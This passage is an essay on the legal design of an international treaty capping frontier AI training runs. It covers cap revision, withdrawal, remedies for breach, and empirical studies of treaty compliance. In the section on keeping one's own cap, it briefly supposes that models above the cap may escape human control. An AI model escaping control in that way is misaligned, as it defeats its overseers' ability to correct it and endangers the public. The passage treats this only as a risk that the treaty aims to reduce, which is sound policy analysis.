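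Better methods also make it easier to cheat. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that may go unregistered under their draft, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do equivalent work in 27 days after three years. The draft's ban on research is meant to slow these gains, and without it the limits would not stay effective for long.

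### Whether states consent to a revised cap

The parties could renegotiate the cap, but this is slow. Villalobos and Maas fear that an exact treaty would lock in its rules for decades because treaties with many parties are hard to amend. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so parties could end up with different caps.

A treaty could instead set a schedule, for example by cutting the cap to a third every year. Each government would consent to every number when it joined. After three years, the cap would be about five times too strict if the true yearly gain were 1.8-fold, or about five times too loose if it were 5.3-fold. A fixed cap could be about 150 times too loose by then. But a schedule cannot respond to a sudden invention, and the cap would keep tightening even if researchers found a way to make powerful models safe.

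An expert body could respond to both. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body may change the thresholds at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

The usual argument for binding a government to a new number it never agreed to is that it agreed to the procedure for changing the number. Similarly, a homeowner with a variable-rate mortgage has agreed in advance to pay the new rate when it rises. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on substances it already covers, and the new limits bind every party. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The 1987 text only required developed countries to halve their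 use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but in 1990 the parties used this procedure to require a complete phase-out by 2000. Adding a new substance still requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

The reply is convincing as long as the revision stays within the power that states delegated. A power to adjust a cap plainly covers lowering it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, but it would not cover banning AI chips.

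American courts may not enforce an AI cap that a treaty's parties revise later. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because of doubts about whether Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. The United States could still be obligated to other states to comply with a revised AI cap, but it might need a new regulation after each revision to make its companies comply.

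Consent also means less for some parties than for others. The United States and China could each veto a lasting change to the thresholds, but Britain or a Gulf state could not. Under the draft, the Executive Council could even amend the treaty without the agreement of such states. By joining, they would consent in advance to nearly anything the United States and China jointly decided. Such consent is legally valid, but much easier to defend if a state that dislikes the result can leave.

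The whaling convention lets a government remain a member without being bound by a new whaling limit, provided it objects in time. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium and still hunts whales commercially. This right to object protects consent very well, but it would make a cap on frontier AI useless if the United States or China objected.

Even a draft this detailed leaves room for argument. One clause keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days, while another gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. If the body halved the cap in an emergency, it is unclear whether China could veto the change on the second day. Under Article 31, China would cite the veto clause as context, and the United States would reply that an emergency power is pointless if one member can cancel it at once. The American reading seems slightly better, but adding a sentence that says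 whether the veto applies during the thirty days would be more useful than either argument.

### Leaving an AI treaty

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The Human Rights Committee replied that states could not withdraw from the treaty, and North Korea later resumed submitting reports.

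Governments seldom accept permanent limits on their weapons. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their termination provisions mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. Several of the arms treaties allow this if a state decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

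The United States used such a withdrawal clause to leave the ABM Treaty. In December 2001 President Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice and argued that the treaty hindered US defense against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia did not claim it was illegal, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush withdrew without asking it. A group of congressmen sued, and a judge dismissed the case.

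The clause left little room for dispute, because the withdrawing state decides whether its supreme interests are in danger. Other states can still contest a withdrawal. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other parties still do not recognise its withdrawal. An AI treaty with the same clause would bind the United States until its president chose to leave and the notice period ended. This still differs from a political commitment, which a government can drop without having to give notice.

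### When circumstances change

A state without a usable exit clause might argue that the world has changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of their remaining obligations. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

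Hungary made this argument, as well as pleading necessity, over the Danube dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia in 1977. At that time both countries were communist and expected to integrate their economies. By 1992, when Hungary declared the treaty at an end, communism had collapsed, the project looked less profitable, and people knew and cared more about environmental damage. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the ICJ rejected the argument. It held that the political system had not been an essential basis of the agreement, that the fall in profitability did not radically transform the parties' duties, and that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty let the parties adapt the project. It added that this argument should succeed only in exceptional cases.

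Finke suggests that Article 62 could apply to an AI treaty if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That argument would probably fail because negotiators would certainly foresee an outsider catching up, as Finke does. The change would also affect what the members gained from the cap but wouldn't make the cap harder to stay below. In a 1973 ruling on Iceland's fishing limits, the ICJ required a change that had made performance "essentially different" from what the state had originally undertaken.

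A sudden leap in training methods would give a state a better case for leaving the treaty because of changed circumstances, since a cap that once restrained only giant projects might then allow dangerous ones. But a state that wanted a stricter cap could adopt one at home. And if the treaty let an expert body revise the number, a court could reply, as one did in Hungary's case, that the parties had expected change and provided for it. A revision clause therefore makes it harder to escape the treaty by pleading changed circumstances, which is another reason to include one.

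### How much notice to give

An exit clause needs a notice period, and the two most detailed proposals differ sharply on its length. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements.

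Scher and colleagues would make withdrawal take twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could impose sanctions and ultimately resort to sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues are worried about a member that leaves, whereas Finke is mainly worried about trapping members while an outsider catches up.

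Both risks are real, but four months seems too short if the member leaving is the United States or China. Each already has large data centres for running existing models and could switch many of their chips to training as soon as the notice expired, so the time it takes to build a data centre would give the remaining members little protection. Requiring a member to hand over its chips before leaving would solve this problem, but few governments would sign a treaty with that requirement, and a government determined to leave might well ignore it.

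Finke would also limit the treaty to five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A short term might make the treaty easier to sign, but Finke admits that companies expecting it to lapse would spend its last months preparing to train much larger models. He would leave out a right for individual countries to withdraw if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

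A state that left an AI treaty would still have some legal obligations. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, the end of a treaty does not affect rights and duties that arose while it was being carried out, so a state that trained a banned model in March and left in June would still have to answer for that training. Under Article 43, it would also keep any duties it had under international law independently of the treaty. For a country with frontier developers, these are mainly the customary duties of care, and its lawyers would again have to estimate what custom requires.

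## What a state may lawfully do when another breaks the treaty

A state that breaks an AI treaty must stop the breach and repair the damage, but there is no international police force to make it do so. The other parties have to rely on courts, the UN Security Council or their own leverage. Most of these remedies require someone's agreement, often that of the state that broke the treaty.

### Suing before the International Court of Justice

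The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent. They can consent in advance by making declarations under the *optional clause* in Article 36 of its Statute. More than seventy states have declarations in force, many with exceptions. A state facing a claim can rely on the other side's exceptions as well as its own.

The Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2019) lists Australia, but Australia could not use its declaration to sue the United States over the Medicare breach, because the United States withdrew its own in 1985. The People's Republic of China told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration China's Nationalist government had made in 1946, and it has never made one itself. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has a declaration in force.

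States can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in a particular treaty by including one sentence that lets any party submit a dispute about the treaty to the Court. The United States agreed to many such clauses after the Second World War, but has left several after the Court ruled against it. In March 2005 it withdrew from a protocol on consular disputes, a year after Mexico had won a case under it. In October 2018 it announced that it was ending its 1955 treaty with Iran, on the day the Court ordered it to ease some sanctions. China usually excludes such clauses when it joins a treaty.

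The existing AI texts do not require either country to change how it handles disputes. The Council of Europe's convention lets the parties choose their own peaceful means of settling disputes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sends disputes to its Executive Council, and its article on disputes does not mention a court.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s, the United States backed the contras against Nicaragua's government, and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984, expecting Nicaragua to sue, the United States told the UN that its declaration under Article 36 no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued on 9 April, relying on the declarations both countries had made under that article (International Court of Justice, 1986).

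The Court rejected this manoeuvre because the American declaration of 1946 had promised six months' notice of termination. The United States also objected, correctly, that Nicaragua had never completed the formalities for its own declaration of 1929. The Court upheld that declaration anyway, partly because official publications had listed Nicaragua as accepting jurisdiction for decades and Nicaragua had never denied it. Five judges disagreed, but most of them accepted that a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries gave the Court some jurisdiction. In November 1984 the Court therefore found by fifteen votes to one that it had jurisdiction. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985, and the Court continued without it.

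One American exception succeeded. The 1946 declaration excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every party that the decision would affect was also before the Court, and El Salvador, which would be affected, was not. The International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, records that the judges voted eleven to four to apply this exception. They therefore could not decide whether the United States had violated the UN Charter. Instead, they applied customary international law, which contained much the same rules on force and intervention.

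On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated customary law by supporting the contras, attacking Nicaraguan ports and mining the harbours. It rejected the defence that the United States was protecting El Salvador, and ordered the United States to stop and pay reparation. A state suing over a treaty cap on AI training could not count on custom in the same way, because if an exception to jurisdiction prevented the court from applying the treaty, there would be no customary cap to apply instead.

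Nicaragua then asked the Security Council to call for compliance. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case at the ICJ may go to the Council if the loser does not comply, and the Council may decide on measures to enforce the judgment. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution in July 1986 and again in October, with three abstaining each time, but the United States vetoed it both times. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but this rule does not cover votes under Article 94. In November the General Assembly called for full compliance, but it can only make recommendations.

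The United States never paid Nicaragua compensation, and Congress approved $100 million for the contras that autumn. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped its claim before the Court had fixed an amount. Nicaragua could prove that the United States had consented to jurisdiction, and it won on nearly every important point of law, but it still depended on the United States to pay.

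### Suspending the treaty

A state that cannot sue may be able to stop performing its side of the treaty. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows this after a *material breach*, which means either repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Whether a violation is material depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so a training run two per cent over the cap might qualify.

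In a treaty between two states, the injured state may end or suspend the treaty without anyone else's agreement. In a larger treaty, all the other parties must agree unanimously to end it or suspend it for everyone. One party may act alone in two situations. If the breach specially affects it, it may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of them may suspend its own performance altogether. The International Law Commission had disarmament in mind when it drafted this last rule, because a state cannot rearm against one neighbour and stay disarmed towards the rest. Similarly, if Britain trains a model above a treaty's training cap because China did, it cannot still be observing the cap towards the other parties.

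Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires written notice, of three months unless the matter is especially urgent, and an attempt at peaceful settlement if the other side objects. Hungary gave six days' notice when it ended its dam treaty with Czechoslovakia in May 1992. The ICJ held that Hungary had acted prematurely, because Czechoslovakia's alternative scheme did not violate the treaty until Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube that October. Hungary had also broken the treaty first. Both sides in the case accepted that the rules on notice at least broadly reflect custom, so the United States could hardly ignore them on the ground that it is not a party to the Convention.

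Suspension can lead to the end of a treaty, as it did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia then suspended its obligations too, and the treaty ended that August. The United States had followed the rules, but neither country still had a duty to give up the missiles that the treaty had banned.

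### Countermeasures

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. The injured state temporarily withholds something that it owes the wrongdoer. It needs no one's permission, but it has to meet the conditions in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001):

- *Notice*: it must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
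- *Proportion*: the measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake.
- *No force*: it may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or touch the other side's diplomats.
- *Target*: it still owes other states whatever it owed them before.
- *Reversibility*: as far as possible, it must choose measures that it can undo, and end them once the wrongdoer complies.

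It must also suspend its measures if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides.

The 1978 dispute over air services between the United States and France helps show what counts as a proportionate response. France would not let Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. The harms were unequal, but the tribunal accepted the American response, partly because the dispute involved a principle as well as one airline's losses. In contrast, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia acted disproportionately when it diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water after Hungary abandoned their joint project.

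An injured state may respond by suspending a different kind of obligation from the one the wrongdoer broke. The International Law Commission rejected a rule that the two must match, because it would favour a state whose conduct was too outrageous for its victim to decently copy. A government may therefore answer a breach of an AI treaty by suspending the other state's landing rights. However, the closer the measure is to the original breach, the easier it is to show that it is proportionate.

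A state needs no legal justification for responses that are unfriendly but lawful, such as recalling its ambassador or canceling voluntary aid. Lawyers call these responses *retorsion*. Stopping chip sales is also retorsion unless a trade agreement protects those sales.

It is less clear whether states that the breach did not injure may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission found such practice "embryonic" and left the question open. In 2019 Estonia's president said that other states may help the victim of a cyber operation with countermeasures of their own, and France said a few months later that they may not. A cap on AI training may avoid the problem, since a breach that changes every party's position arguably injures all of them.

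### The Security Council

The Security Council can act without the wrongdoer's consent or a court judgment. If it finds a threat to the peace, it may impose sanctions that every UN member has to carry out, or authorise force. It needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

The Council used this power against North Korea in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The vote was unanimous, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than three years earlier. The Council could respond in the same way to a dangerous AI training run in a country without a veto, but the United States or China could veto any measure against itself. The Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting would not prevent this, because it does not apply to decisions on sanctions or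 force.

### Domestic courts

The violator's own courts may not enforce the treaty either, though its government usually obeys them. In 1993 police in Texas arrested José Medellín, a Mexican national, for murder. They did not tell him that he could have his consulate notified, although the 1963 convention on consular relations required them to. In 2004 the ICJ held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and had to review their convictions and sentences. President Bush instructed the state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

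In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Nobody denied that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States under international law. But the majority held that American courts can enforce a treaty only if it is *self-executing*, that is, intended to operate as domestic law without further legislation, or if Congress has passed a statute to carry it out. The majority read Article 94 of the Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's judgments, as a promise that the political branches would act later. Its other reason was that the Charter's only remedy for ignoring a judgment is an appeal to the Security Council, which the Senate had known the United States could veto. The Court also held that the President could not turn the duty into domestic law on his own.

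Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The ICJ had ordered the United States to prevent the execution while the court considered a further request from Mexico, and in 2009 the court found that the United States had breached that order. Under the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, Texas's refusal did not excuse the United States.

The same could happen with an AI treaty. If OpenAI exceeded a treaty cap that was neither self-executing nor written into a statute, an American judge could not enforce the cap against the company, although the United States would be in breach towards China. Congress could also enact the cap and later loosen it. When a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts apply the newer one, so they would follow the looser statute. A foreign government could not expect much more from Chinese courts. China's constitution does not set the rank of treaties in domestic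 law, and judges apply them mainly where a Chinese statute provides for it.

### A secret training run

Suppose A and B are the only parties to a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations. Each has a veto in the Security Council, and neither has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. The treaty has an exit clause but says nothing about breaches. In March, A learns from a defector and satellite images that B's army used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model over the winter. How well A could confirm this is a separate problem, but if A were wrong, any countermeasures it took would be unlawful.

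In the first month A may:

- demand in writing that B explain the run, stop using the model, secure its weights and admit inspectors, and offer to negotiate;
- cancel a summit, stop sharing safety research that it shares voluntarily, and end chip sales that no agreement protects;
- hold back a shipment of chips that it does owe B under a trade agreement, if waiting would let B use them for another forbidden run;
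- give notice that it intends to suspend or end the treaty;
- bring the matter to the Security Council, where B can veto any measure but has to do so in public.

During the rest of the year, A may:

- take slower and heavier countermeasures, such as freezing B's state assets or suspending B's landing rights, for as long as B refuses to comply;
- suspend the cap or end the treaty once the three months have passed, although B will probably object and the two will then have to look for a settlement;
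- agree with B to send the dispute to arbitrators;
- leave under the exit clause after the notice period.

B's training run is over, so A can no longer demand that B stop it. But the International Law Commission also allows countermeasures to obtain reparation, since otherwise a state could avoid countermeasures by finishing its violation quickly. Reparation should restore the earlier situation as far as possible. B would have to delete the model and anything it had trained on the model's output, though its engineers would keep what they had learned.

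State A may not bomb the data centre. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A cyber operation that wiped the model would also be legally risky. Even if it did not amount to force, A would have to explain why it chose a measure it could not undo.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows military strikes, which they justify as self-defence that may have to be pre-emptive. They cite precedents that include the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, but such attacks are not lawful just because states have carried them out. The UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not obviously an armed attack or the start of one. Although B accepted the clause when it joined,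 Charter duties prevail over those in other treaties, and a treaty is void if it conflicts with the ban on aggression. The clause is therefore a weak legal basis for a war, though it may still deter B.

### Why A may want to keep its own cap

Suspending the cap would give A back the freedom that B has taken for itself, but whether that is a sensible response depends on why A wanted the cap.

If the point was to keep the two armies level, A has good reason to catch up. If the point was to avoid models that nobody can control, A would be adding a second danger to the first. Let each model above the cap have a chance *p* of escaping control, which would cost A 1,000. Matching B's model is worth 30 to A. The numbers are again invented. B's model already exposes A to the risk *p*. If A trains one too, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)², an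 increase of *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 5 per cent, the extra expected loss is

0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 47.5,

which is more than A gains by catching up. At 1 per cent it is only 9.9, and A should suspend. The two sides balance at about 3 per cent.

A government that joined the treaty because it thought the models it forbids were very dangerous has the least to gain from suspending it. State B knows this, so state A's threat to suspend the treaty will not frighten B much. Suspension is also hard to reverse. A can formally resume the cap, but by then A will have its own forbidden model, and B will ask why it should be the first to delete its model.

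A does better to withhold something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several options after a serious violation, including reciprocal non-compliance, sanctions, export controls and the loss of shared benefits from AI. The last three put pressure on B without another large training run. But A may have little else that B needs. If B makes its own chips and trades mostly with other countries, matching B's model may be the only response that puts any pressure on B.

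### Clauses to write in advance

The parties can reduce A's dependence on B by agreeing on the response before any breach. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules for breach, so a clause could keep the cap in force after a violation and list what the injured party may suspend instead, such as chip deliveries or access to shared models. A's domestic critics can fairly say that a treaty without this clause restrains A but not B. The clause would at least show them what A gets in return for staying under the cap.

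Who decides matters as much as the list. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. A state must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls for an inspection. The council can do so only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. An AI treaty with only two parties could give the decision to a panel of technical experts from other countries.

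A clause accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction would add an authoritative finding, and quite possibly a quick order. A month after Nicaragua sued, the court issued an interim order requiring the United States to stop mining Nicaraguan harbours. The final judgment took more than two years, and a forbidden model might be obsolete by then. Arbitration with a sixty-day deadline would suit AI disputes better. B could not escape either procedure by suspending the treaty, because clauses on disputes remain in force when a treaty is suspended. It could still leave under the exit clause, so the treaty should say that the tribunal keeps its jurisdiction over anything B did before leaving.

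The treaty should also require each party to pass a domestic law before it ratifies, with penalties for companies and a regulator that can go to court. Judges would then apply their own country's statute, so it would not matter whether the treaty was self-executing. This would work well against a company that hid a training run from its government, but it would do little about B's army, which was following the government's orders when it trained its model.

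## Whether states keep treaties that no court can enforce

Most treaties have no court to enforce them, but states keep most of them anyway. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that even some realists, who explain world politics by power and self-interest, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread. But much of this record comes from treaties on subjects such as mail and air travel, where a state gains little by cheating. It is less clear that a government would keep a treaty on frontier AI if it thought a forbidden model could give it a lasting advantage and the other side could respond only with countermeasures.

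### Why a government would comply

Guzman explains compliance by self-interest. A state may keep a treaty because the other side would otherwise stop keeping it (*reciprocity*), or because a breach would damage its reputation. He made the point about reputation against Goldsmith and Posner and develops it in *Reputation and International Law* (2008). If the United States broke an AI treaty with China, Japan might demand stricter inspections in its next agreement with Washington, or offer less in return.

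Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, is less confident that concern for reputation makes states keep their treaties. An American president leaves office after eight years at most, so the reputational damage from a broken promise may fall on a successor. Reputations also vary by subject. North Korea's record on nuclear weapons, for example, is a poor guide to how it handles foreign mail. And a government that believes it is competing for lasting military superiority might decide that breaking a treaty is worth the damage to its reputation.

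In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes put less weight on punishment, arguing that states usually intend to comply with their treaties. Governments negotiate terms that suit their interests, officials then follow them by routine, and a state that breaks them has to justify itself to others whose cooperation it needs. A breach is harder to justify if everyone regards the rule as legitimate. Chayes and Chayes attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or slow change at home, and proposed managing compliance through reporting, discussion and technical help. If a British company exceeded a training cap because the regulator had nobody who could check its figures, sending experts would probably achieve more than a trade sanction.

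George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that treaties demand little, as in Guzman's example of a rule that people must breathe oxygen. States decide whether to sign partly based on whether they expect to comply. A *deep* treaty, one that requires states to act very differently than they otherwise would, tempts them more to cheat and so needs stronger enforcement.

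Both sides can be right about different treaties. Chayes and Chayes describe well what happens when a government wants to comply and fails, but their account is less useful for dealing with an army that secretly trains a forbidden model on its government's orders.

### The IMF evidence

Researchers cannot assign treaties to states at random, so they have to compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) makes this comparison for Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts the article promises to make foreign currency available for ordinary payments, such as bills for imports. The article is a good test of compliance without a court because states accept it voluntarily, the IMF offers no direct reward for accepting it, and the IMF very rarely uses its formal penalties.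 Governments are tempted to break the promise when foreign currency runs short.

The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 per cent. The others did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent. After allowing for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons estimated that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She attributes most of the enforcement to markets, because traders and investors can take their business elsewhere. Governments also complied more when others in their region did. This fits her explanation, since a government that imposes restrictions loses less business if its competitors have them too.

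Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that Simmons had overstated the treaty's effect. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature. Comparing signatories with other states can therefore make the treaty seem to cause differences that existed before signature.

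Von Stein therefore built a statistical model to allow for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. With this correction, the treaty made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that the treaty mainly *screens* states, because preparing to sign is demanding enough to deter governments that do not intend to comply.

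Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign sincerely and then face an unforeseen crisis, and it will try harder to avoid restrictions because it has staked its reputation on avoiding them. It may also lift restrictions before signing because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for the improvement.

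Simmons and Hopkins also found a fault in von Stein's model. It used a variable that could equal 1 only for states that had already signed, which made signing almost perfectly predictable and the estimates unreliable. They attributed most of the difference between the two results to other modelling choices, such as how to account for the passage of time. Even on the smallest estimate they discussed, signing cut the chance from 24 to 11 per cent that a country would return to restrictions a year after its last ones.

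Simmons and Hopkins then used a different method, dividing the data into six-year periods and pairing states that signed in the fifth year with states that did not sign. The paired states had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and resembled each other in income, trade and other respects. They could match 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

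That interval runs from a small effect to a very large one, and matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the pairs. But even von Stein found some effect in the first year. The promise itself probably had some effect, though these studies don't establish how large it was or how long it lasted.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, covering many fields. From 24,096 records, it identified 224 relevant studies and combined results from 82 of them in a meta-analysis. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier answered the magazine's question with "Not really."

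Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman. The review found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested four design features in the fields outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The reviewers had planned in advance to compare enforcement mechanisms, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not single them out only because the result was striking.

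Treaties also seemed to do worse when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Studies found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps.

The review's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may appear ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, under which states have phased out nearly all the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful apparent effects, as the review linked it to more child labour. But nearly every country has joined that convention, most within a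 few years, so there are hardly any non-members for comparison.

The result on enforcement may have the same selection problem as the IMF data. States might accept tough penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to another treaty might not improve compliance, although it might keep out states that plan to cheat.

### From currency rules to training runs

Markets would not enforce an AI treaty as well as they enforced the IMF rule. An importer who cannot buy dollars notices at once, and the IMF publishes data on each country's policies. Thousands of traders can then punish the government without coordinating, by doing business elsewhere. Traders would not notice if an army secretly trained a forbidden model, and investors might even reward the country if its models suddenly improved.

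Screening carries over better to AI. A treaty that required states to register their chips, admit inspectors and pass a domestic law before joining would deter some governments that intended to cheat. But a state that qualifies in 2027 may have different leaders by 2029, or discover a training method that makes cheating much more attractive. Von Stein warns that if the conditions that led a state to accept Article VIII change, its commitment appears to do little to constrain it. Conditions could change much faster in AI than in currency policy.

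The review by Hoffman and colleagues supports writing penalties into an AI treaty. Its finding about smaller forums also favours starting with a few countries. However, the review excluded treaties between two states, so it provides no direct evidence on a treaty between the United States and China.

The poor result for transparency is worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on inspections, but in many human rights treaties transparency means that governments write reports about themselves. That is clearly different from being inspected by another state. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and watched missiles being destroyed. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991 without a court to compel them. This is only one case, and the treaty later collapsed.

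### When the fear of losing a treaty is enough

Extending the calculation about incident warnings shows when reciprocity alone makes a state keep a treaty, even if cheating takes time to detect. Two states again deal with each other in rounds, which could be months or years. While both keep the treaty, each gains *R* per round. A state that cheats gains a larger amount, *T*, per round until the other finds out. The treaty then breaks down for good, and each gains *P* per round, which is less than *R*.

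As before, *d* is the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the current one. Let *k* be the number of rounds before the other state detects the cheating. Keeping the treaty for ever is worth

*R*/(1 − *d*).

Cheating is worth

[*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* × *d*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*),

because the cheat collects *T* for *k* rounds and *P* in every round after that. Keeping the treaty is at least as good if

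*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If *T* rises to 50, it becomes 47/49, or about 0.96. The lowest value of *d* at which the state complies is then:

| Gain from cheating | Detection after one round (*k* = 1) | Detection after three rounds (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| *T* = 50 | 0.959 | 0.986 |

Even a fairly impatient government complies when the prize is small and detection is quick, but almost no government is patient enough to comply when the prize is large and detection is slow. The weight *d* also reflects doubts about whether the treaty will last. If a government cared equally about every round but saw a 2 per cent chance per round that the treaty would end for a reason other than cheating, its *d* would be 0.98. It would cheat in the last case, but with *T* = 5 and *k* = 1 it would comply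 even if the chance of the treaty ending were nearly 50 per cent per round.

Faster detection gives states a much stronger reason to keep a treaty. Suppose a government values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, and receives 50 a month while it cheats undetected, 3 while all parties comply, and 1 after its cheating is detected. It will keep the treaty if others would detect cheating within four months, but not if they would need five.

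The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when detection is slow. It banned a class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a huge weapons programme. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention entered into force. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, so it had little reason to cheat even though it distrusted the Soviet Union.

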